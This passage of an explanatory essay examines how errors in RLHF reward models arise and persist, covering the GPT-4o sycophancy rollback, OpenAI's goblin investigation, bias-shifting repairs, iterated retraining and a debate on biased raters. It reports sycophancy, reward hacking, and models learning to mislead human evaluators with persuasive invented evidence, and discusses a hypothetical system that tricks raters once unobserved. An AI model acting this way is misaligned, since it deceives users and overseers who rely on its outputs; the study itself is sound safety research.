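For the third measure, the researchers had another language model rewrite 1 percent of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell 3 percentage points, to 71 percent. Of the features they tracked, only positive sentiment had a significant effect. The odds of a correct ranking flipping rose 13 percent if the preferred text became less positive, and 12 percent if the rejected text became more positive. These are modest effects in a small, old reward model, but a change of tone shouldn't reverse a judgement about harm.

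SEAL's researchers wrote its list of features themselves. Other methods search the labels for features that nobody named in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break text representations into a limited number of active features. It separates the preferences that a dataset could reveal from those that its annotators express. If both answers in every pair correct the tenant, the dataset can't reveal a preference for flattery, so failing to find one isn't evidence that raters lack it.

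*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses human choices into written principles that developers can check for signs of unwanted bias. Lamparth and colleagues report that a principle favouring neutrality over information reproduced 58.0 percent of the relevant human choices in one dataset and 40.8 percent in another. A principle that helps predict the labels in one dataset can therefore mislead in another.

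Test sets also contain such patterns. *UNMASK* (2026) applied automatic feature discovery to RewardBench 2 and found that apologetic refusals very strongly predicted the preferred response in safety questions, with an odds ratio of 161. Didactic openings helped predict which response was preferred in mathematics questions, and markdown headers did so in factual questions. The refusal pattern does not prove that the labels are wrong, because refusing a dangerous request may well be right. However, a reward model could get part of its test score from these patterns without evaluating the content.

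### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

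The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, the use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because it can favour agreeable responses.

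A small calculation shows how changing the weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above flattery, and user feedback scores it 1 point below. With weights of 80 and 20 percent, flattery's combined score is 0.6 points lower than the correction's, and optimisation at beta = 2 reduces flattery from 20 to 7 percent of answers. With weights of 40 and 60 percent, flattery's score is 0.2 points higher, and the same optimisation raises its share from 20 to 27 percent. Both signals are the same in the two cases, and every response may be of a familiar kind.

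| Check before release | Result | Did it share the bias of user feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Not necessarily, but none specifically tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users | Those users seemed to like it | Yes, since it relied on users' ratings, preferences and usage |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off | Less so, since the testers knew OpenAI's written standards for model behaviour |

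The A/B test could repeat the error in the training feedback, even though it used new users and the finished model. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, other users will probably do the same in the test. A larger test would have measured their approval more precisely without showing whether it was deserved. The offline evaluations could miss the problem for a simpler reason, since even a perfectly accurate test of coding may give the model no occasion to flatter.

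The expert testers had the most relevant knowledge, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed a vague objection against favourable numbers, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users. This phase could reveal problems if users explain what they dislike, but their approval alone would have the same weakness as the A/B test.

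This was at least partly a label error by OpenAI's own standards, because its published guidelines discouraged sycophancy and some of the ratings favoured it. The company did not publish a comparison with each change removed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings rather than from memory or the other changes.

### The goblin investigation

In the second case, a habit spread through several generations of models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an increase in metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked that the check include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did not seem alarming at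 the time.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a breakdown by type of user gave the first clue. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language. This personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets audited. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to outputs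 produced without the instructions. Some model outputs were also used as examples for later fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit.

An expert who checked answers one at a time could easily have missed this. One "little goblin" in a metaphor is harmless, so the expert might pass all 300 answers in a sample of 300. The problem was how often the word "goblin" appeared, which can only be seen by counting it over many answers, and someone had to suspect the word before they would count it.

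The comparison exposed a fault in the reward, but OpenAI's account does not establish that the fault was label error. It doesn't identify whether the Nerdy signal came from human choices, an AI judge with written instructions, or something else. Raters may have enjoyed the creatures, or creature words may have been a proxy for playfulness. A judge may also have followed an instruction to reward playful language more literally than intended. Distinguishing these explanations would require showing the paired outputs to whoever or whatever supplied the original judgements.

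The comparison was also less controlled than a one-attribute test. Two outputs for the same task can differ in more than whether they mention a goblin, and those with goblins may have been more playful throughout. Rewriting each output to remove only the creature would have isolated the word's effect. OpenAI still had enough evidence to act, so it retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so for that model OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress the creatures.

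### Correct scores on the wrong sample

A developer who has removed a bias from a reward model may be unable to confirm the repair, even with perfect knowledge of the intended reward, if the test responses differ from those the optimised policy produces. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the audit distribution, on which developers test a reward model, from the policy-induced distribution, which the optimised policy produces. They prove that results on the audit distribution can be identical whether a repair succeeds, shifts the policy along another unwanted feature, or makes the policy worse.

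Their proof describes each response by three numbers, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. The intended reward is quality alone. The faulty learned reward is the sum of all three, and the repair subtracts length:

$$\hat r=\text{length}+\text{confidence}+\text{quality}\quad\longrightarrow\quad \hat r'=\text{confidence}+\text{quality}$$

In the audit data the three numbers are uncorrelated. Lamparth and colleagues then consider four base policies in which length correlates differently with the other two. All the distributions are normal, so the optimised policy has a simple form: if the reward adds up the features with weights c, and Σ is the base policy's covariance matrix, the average features become βΣc. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −β times the correlation between length and confidence. It changes average quality by −β times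 the correlation between length and quality. At beta = 1 the four cases are:

| Length and confidence in the base policy | Length and quality in the base policy | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence shifts |
| +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution: confidence shifts and quality falls |
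| Uncorrelated | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection: quality falls |

The repair helps if long answers tend to be worse, because rewarding length had been lowering quality. But if long answers tend to be better, the length reward had been raising quality somewhat by accident. The audit data cannot show which is the case, because the audit responses, their old and new scores and their true quality are the same in all four rows, and so is any statistic computed from them.

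Confidence falls in the two middle rows. This is still an example of a bias moving elsewhere, because Lamparth and colleagues count a shift in either direction. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5 instead, confidence would rise by 0.5 under the same formula.

The proof depends on the audit data differing from the base policy's responses. If the audit data come from the base policy and the developer knows beta, the developer can estimate what the optimised policy will do by weighting each response by exp(beta times reward). The estimate is unreliable when optimisation favours responses that are rare under the base policy, such as the invented statute, because even a large sample may not contain them.

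Tests that use only the order of the scores also miss changes in scale. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as doubling beta. In the tenant's case, it would raise flattery at beta = 2 from 65 to 93 percent. A repair often changes the spread of the scores, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting it before and after.

### A length penalty that produced overconfidence

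The length-penalty experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and trained four policies at each penalty level.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
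| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 25% | 30% | 41% |

A developer who looked only at length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the penalty a success. On open-ended questions, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, mostly because accuracy fell. Confidence rose by only 4 points. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were correct. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

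Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Penalising length discourages careful qualifications, and earlier work found that reward models give lower scores to correct answers that hedge. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether the reward for confidence had come to influence the trained policies more. They also did not measure refusals. Accuracy at the highest penalty is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 29 to 52 percent, and the experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

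A published method is designed to remove the relationship between length and reward after a reward model has been trained. In a retest averaged over five reward models, the correlation across all responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. That correlation reflected differences between prompts, which best-of-N selection doesn't use because it compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On GSM8K, the method lowered the accuracy of the selected answers by 3.6 points for one reward model.

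### What a test of a repair should include

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to confirm a successful repair. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the new retests. Twelve others reported that the optimised policy improved, but did not track enough other features to rule out a shift. The remaining thirteen did not measure how true reward changed under an optimised policy. Many of the methods may still work, because the finding concerns only the evidence for them.

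Scores on audit data are still informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with the quality of PPO policies. Such scores can help in choosing which reward models to try, but the chosen models still need to be tested in use.

The remedy is to optimise against both the original and the repaired reward model, then compare what the two policies produce. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough to distinguish the four outcomes. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by the averages that the comparison measures. For the optimisation, they recommend best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two base policies of different origins. The comparison should include true reward, length, confidence and sycophancy.

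True reward has to come from informed judgements, so the limits of expert audits apply here too. Detecting a change also takes more data than bounding a rate. If the error rate rises from 5 to 8 percent after a repair, the difference is only 1.5 standard errors with 300 answers from each policy, and reaching two standard errors takes about 540 from each.

Even then, the result applies only to the features measured. A panel that measured length, confidence and sycophancy would not have covered goblins, which OpenAI included in its check because a researcher happened to notice them.

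## Whether fresh labels and retraining are enough

A developer who finds a fault in a reward model can collect new comparisons and retrain it. The developer samples responses from the current policy, asks raters to compare them, retrains the reward model, optimises the policy a little further and repeats. If this happens often enough, the reward model may never have to score responses very unlike those it was trained on. It only has to be right about the responses the policy will produce before the next labels arrive. If the reward model is frozen instead, optimisation keeps moving the policy away from the responses it was trained to score.

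### What each round repairs

Suppose the base policy is answering the tenant who wrongly believes that a landlord can never enter without notice. It corrects the mistake in 79.9 percent of answers, flatters the tenant in 20 percent, and produces garbled legal code in the remaining 0.1 percent. Raters and developers would both score the garbled text 3 points below a correction, but no rater has seen any, and the first reward model happens to score it 5 points above. The raters and the reward model score flattery 1 point above a correction, while the developers would score it 2.2 points below. Each round of optimisation starts from the base policy and uses beta = 2.

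| | Corrects | Flatters | Garbled | Average rater reward | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 79.9% | 20% | 0.1% | +0.20 | −0.44 |
| First round | 3% | 6% | 91% | −2.66 | −2.85 |
| Second round, after raters compare the garbled answers | 35% | 65% | under 0.001% | +0.65 | −1.43 |

After retraining, the policy no longer produces garbled text. The raters now prefer it to the base policy, but by the developers' standard it is worse than before RLHF began. Further rounds from the base policy change nothing, because the learned reward already equals the rater reward. If each later round started from the previous round's policy, flattery would rise to 93 and then 99 percent.

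Fresh labels can also expose a shortcut, because optimisation tends to produce responses that have the feature without the quality it used to accompany. Once a robot carries the spoon behind the person's head, a rater can compare that movement with a successful one. This stops working if nearly every response has the feature. When a share p of responses has it, two random responses differ in it with probability 2p(1−p), which is 48 percent at p = 0.6 but 2 percent at p = 0.99. New comparisons then contain almost no information about the feature, so the developer should keep the older ones too.

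### Experiments with repeated retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop for four rounds. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a larger "gold" reward model stood in for the raters, and in each round it labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models trained on these labels had 70 million.

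The gap between learned and gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and turned negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the base policy. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance for every method of combining the data, as long as each round restarted from the base policy. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of learned and gold reward diverged again at high KL, where the policy had moved away from the newly labelled responses.

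Training on the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because the last reward model then had four times as much data as the first. But fresh labels helped even without more data, since a reward model trained only on the newest batch, which was no larger than the first, also did much better than the first-round model.

The policy's starting point also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy instead of restarting from the base policy, early overoptimisation was hard to undo, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting was the most robust choice, though it limits how far the policy can eventually improve.

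In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind shortened each round to 64 comparisons and updated the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy after every round. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the algorithm requested a label for the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, or about 300 rounds, the policy matched one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. The researchers extrapolate that a million labels used with their method would be as effective as a billion used in the ordinary way.

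If that holds up, it would be practical for developers to keep the learning error small throughout training. But the experiment could not reveal label error. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied every label and also evaluated the finished policies, so if it had rewarded flattery, a more flattering policy would have counted as better. Once the whole ensemble had learned to reward flattery, the algorithm would also rarely collect labels that tested for it.

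*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that updates the reward model during training using the policy's own outputs. After a filter removes ambiguous outputs, the reward model's scores divide the rest into positive and negative examples, and the reward model trains on these. If it already scores flattery a point higher, flattering answers will tend to end up among the positive examples. These updates add no new human judgement, so they are even less likely to correct a label error than fresh labels from biased raters.

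### Retraining on known exploits

Another approach is to find out how a policy exploits the reward model and train against those exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tries this on a policy that writes a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The paper estimates true quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6.

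During optimisation against the reward model alone, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39 while the learned reward kept rising. Two other AI judges rated the same conversations and also found a decline. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

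The researchers' own remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training without changing the reward model. Every five steps, a language model searches 32 responses for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. A judge then checks all later responses for these habits and deducts half a point for each one it finds. With these penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. The 20 habits found in the counselling run included asking several questions at once and crediting patients with insights they had not expressed.

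Baldo and colleagues then used the discovered habits to retrain the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples. In each new pair, the preferred reply showed none of the habits and the rejected reply showed at least one. A new policy hacked the retrained reward model too. Its MindEval score rose and then fell while the learned reward climbed, and its bad habits were mostly different from the earlier ones. Test accuracy was 78.48 percent before retraining and 78.61 percent after, so what the retraining had changed could not be seen from test accuracy.

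This result points mainly to learning error. The new pairs seem to have corrected many of the habits they covered, but optimisation then produced others that the training data did not rule out. Some of the habits may reflect label error. A psychologist comparing two replies might prefer the one that restates the patient's words at length, and would have no reason to mind a single "Okay". Baldo and colleagues did not ask psychologists to compare the hacked replies with better ones, which could have distinguished label error from learning error.

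The experiment also tested a weaker remedy than continual relabelling. No person labelled the new pairs. The preferred replies had to score above the 75th percentile under the old reward model, so the new model may have learned some of the old one's other mistakes. The researchers retrained only once, and several rounds of retraining, each with psychologists' labels on the latest replies, might have worked better.

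### Responses that make raters less accurate

The hopeful argument depends on raters judging the new policy's responses about as well as they judged the old ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption with 45 human evaluators. For QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right. For APPS, a set of programming problems, they had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Each evaluator saw a question only once and did not know whether the output came from before or after RLHF.

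| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, human judgements of arguments for an answer | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, the two simplest tests for each problem | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

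After RLHF, evaluators approved more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the first reward and by 18.3 on APPS. The model's invented evidence, which was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before RLHF, became more persuasive, and its arguments for wrong answers became more consistent. Its wrong programs became harder to read but could pass all the tests that the evaluators wrote.

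Reduced effort by the evaluators does not explain the result. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after RLHF, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests of their own. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

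Each response may have had the same label error before and after training, while the policy moved to responses where that error was larger. A distribution shift can therefore increase the average label error as well as the learning error. On QuALITY, evaluators rejected most wrong answers before RLHF but accepted about two-thirds of them afterwards. If the same people had labelled the new outputs under the same time limit, the fresh labels would have been worse than the old ones.

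Later criticism makes the size of this effect uncertain. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and the forum version of their critique adds that this has happened in production systems.

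The bugs were in the model's training, so they do not by themselves invalidate the evaluators' judgements of its outputs. Those judgements still show that some wrong answers fool careful people much more often than others do. But the critique leaves it unclear whether ordinary RLHF moves a policy towards such answers and, if so, how quickly.

### Predictable errors and noisy labels

In the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre and John Wentworth (2023) discuss a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky about how much harm a lasting bias does. Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, includes the claim as number 20 on his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best prediction of their answers includes the errors. He concludes that an AI system that perfectly learned and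 perfectly maximised the raters' reward would kill them.

Reward models are trained to predict raters' choices, so they learn the raters' biases too. Suppose 73 percent of raters prefer flattery, but a reward model has learned the intended reward, which predicts that 10 percent will. Its average loss is 1.71 per comparison. A reward model that reproduces the bias has a loss of 0.58, so training will move the first model towards the second. A more capable network will only reproduce the bias more accurately.

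One reply is that neural networks tolerate many wrong labels. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when the training data contain twenty random labels for every correct one. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, the correct digit is still the most common label, with about 14 percent of the total against just under 10 percent for each wrong digit. Raters' mistakes might therefore reduce a robust learner's accuracy only a little.

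But a network can learn the wrong answer when label errors are systematic rather than random. If people label most images of a 1 as a 7, the network will learn to call them 7s. The tenant's case is like this, because most raters choose the wrong answer.

The reply is stronger when raters are biased but a majority still choose correctly. Suppose 40 percent of raters prefer flattery, where the intended figure is 10 percent. At beta = 2, optimisation cuts flattery from 20 to 10 percent of answers, whereas unbiased labels would have cut it to 0.3 percent. The bias prevents much of the possible improvement but doesn't make the policy worse than it was.

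In OpenAI's experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels. The strong model often became more accurate than the weaker one, so it had not copied every mistake. But when the weaker model's mistakes were easy to predict, the strong model copied many of them.

### What a slightly wrong reward can cost

Tyre grants that raters are biased but asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. Wentworth replies that "bias" understates the problem, because in many situations people's ratings are extremely far from what they want. An approximation that was roughly right everywhere would be fine, so Wentworth describes Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when it becomes a target, as a problem of generalisation rather than approximation.

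Tyre offers a counterexample. At 20, he tried to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and drifted towards lighter books. Page count had always overstated the value of such books, so the problem did not come from meeting a new kind of case.

A short derivation shows what both of them have right. Let J*(π) be the average intended reward of a policy π, and J_H(π) its average rater reward. Suppose the two rewards differ by at most e on every prompt-response pair, once the arbitrary zero for each prompt has a suitable value. The two averages then differ by at most e for any policy. Let π* be the policy with the highest intended reward and π_H the one with the highest rater reward. Then

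$$J^*(\pi_H)\;\ge\;J_H(\pi_H)-e\;\ge\;J_H(\pi^*)-e\;\ge\;J^*(\pi^*)-2e$$

The first and third steps each replace one reward with the other, which introduces an error of at most e. The middle step holds because no policy has a higher rater reward than π_H. Perfectly optimising the raters' reward therefore loses at most 2e.

The loss can come close to this limit. Suppose that e is 0.1, and that one answer is worth 1.00 but raters value it at 0.90, while another is worth 0.81 but raters value it at 0.91. Optimisation selects the second answer and loses 0.19, just under the limit of 0.2. If the learned reward also differs from the rater reward by at most d everywhere, the limit becomes 2(e + d) by the same reasoning. Retraining can shrink d, but more labels from the same raters do not change e.

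The derivation does not depend on whether a response is familiar. Tyre's light books do damage because the measure rates them far too high, however many such books he had already read. Wentworth is right that a uniformly small error does little harm. For the tenant's question, the label error is 3.2 points. If it is split evenly between the two kinds of answer, e is 1.6 and the limit is 3.2. The actual loss from always flattering the tenant instead of always correcting the mistake is 2.2 points.

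A small e is reassuring only if the scale of the intended reward reflects the size of the harm, and the log-odds scale used so far does not. If 99 percent of ideal raters would prefer a clean copy of an answer to one with a spelling mistake, the two rewards differ by 4.6 points. The difference is the same if 99 percent would reject an answer that recommends a fatal dose of a medicine. A developer who wants the rewards to reflect the difference in harm must use a scale that penalises the fatal dose much more, and then a rater who overlooks the dose makes e very large.

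### Accuracy everywhere

Optimists can point out that the proof doesn't require raters to be accurate about every response. Its first step fails only if raters overrate the responses that π_H produces, and its third step fails only if they underrate the responses that π* produces. It makes no difference if raters think a terrible answer is even worse than it is. Wentworth allows a similar exception where both the approximation and the true value are very low.

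Limited optimisation relaxes the condition further. Suppose the developer never lets any response become more than N times as likely as under the base policy. If the average size of the label error over the base policy's responses is ε, the average over any permitted policy's responses is at most Nε. Among the permitted policies, choosing the one with the highest rater reward therefore costs at most

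$$2N\varepsilon$$

Suppose one answer in a thousand cites the invented statute, raters overrate it by 10 points, and they make no other errors. Then ε is 0.01, and the limit is 0.32 points for N = 16 and 20 points for N = 1,000, which is too high to be useful. A developer who keeps N low, or stays close to the base policy in some other way, can tolerate severe errors as long as they are rare in the base policy's answers.

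Tyre also argues that, although people's idea of happiness is vague, a very large number of varied examples might still determine every aspect of it that matters, and whatever they left undetermined would be harmless. A commenter on the dialogue notes that even errors of unlimited size need not ruin the outcome. If the score is the sum of true value and an independent error, and extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, then selecting ever higher scores also selects ever higher true value.

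Another commenter objects that independence is a poor assumption, because an error that comes from misunderstanding the goal depends on the goal. Tricking raters would be a clear example of this dependence. It works by making a bad response look good, so the largest errors occur where the true value is low.

The pessimists' strongest argument is that optimisation selects for these responses, and that a more capable policy will find more of them. Wentworth expects training to favour a system that aims at high ratings over one that aims at what the ratings are meant to measure, because the first earns more reward whenever the two goals differ. For example, if ratings depended on a few camera images of the world, a powerful enough system could make those images look good regardless of what it did to everything else.

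Tyre objects that raters would punish any such behaviour they saw in a simulation. Wentworth answers that the system could avoid tricking simulated people because the real raters would mark it down, then trick the real raters once it had the chance. Tyre finds the argument plausible but is unsure whether it describes the systems people will actually build. Current language models may rely more on a collection of learned habits than on explicit planning to get a high rating.

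The pessimists' argument does not require a system that plans in this way. If the effect that Wen and colleagues reported occurs in ordinary RLHF, the label error on the policy's responses grows as training continues, so ε measured on the base policy's responses is a poor estimate of the error in later rounds. Wen and colleagues add that developers who spot-check the outputs are human too and may be fooled by the same answers.

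The optimists' conditions can be met for the tenant's question. An expert can look up the law, estimate the raters' error and check again after each round, while the developer limits how far the policy moves between rounds. But nobody can estimate e or ε for work that no available expert can check, such as a long proof or a plan whose effects take decades to appear, so a developer cannot use either bound to show that a lasting bias is harmless.
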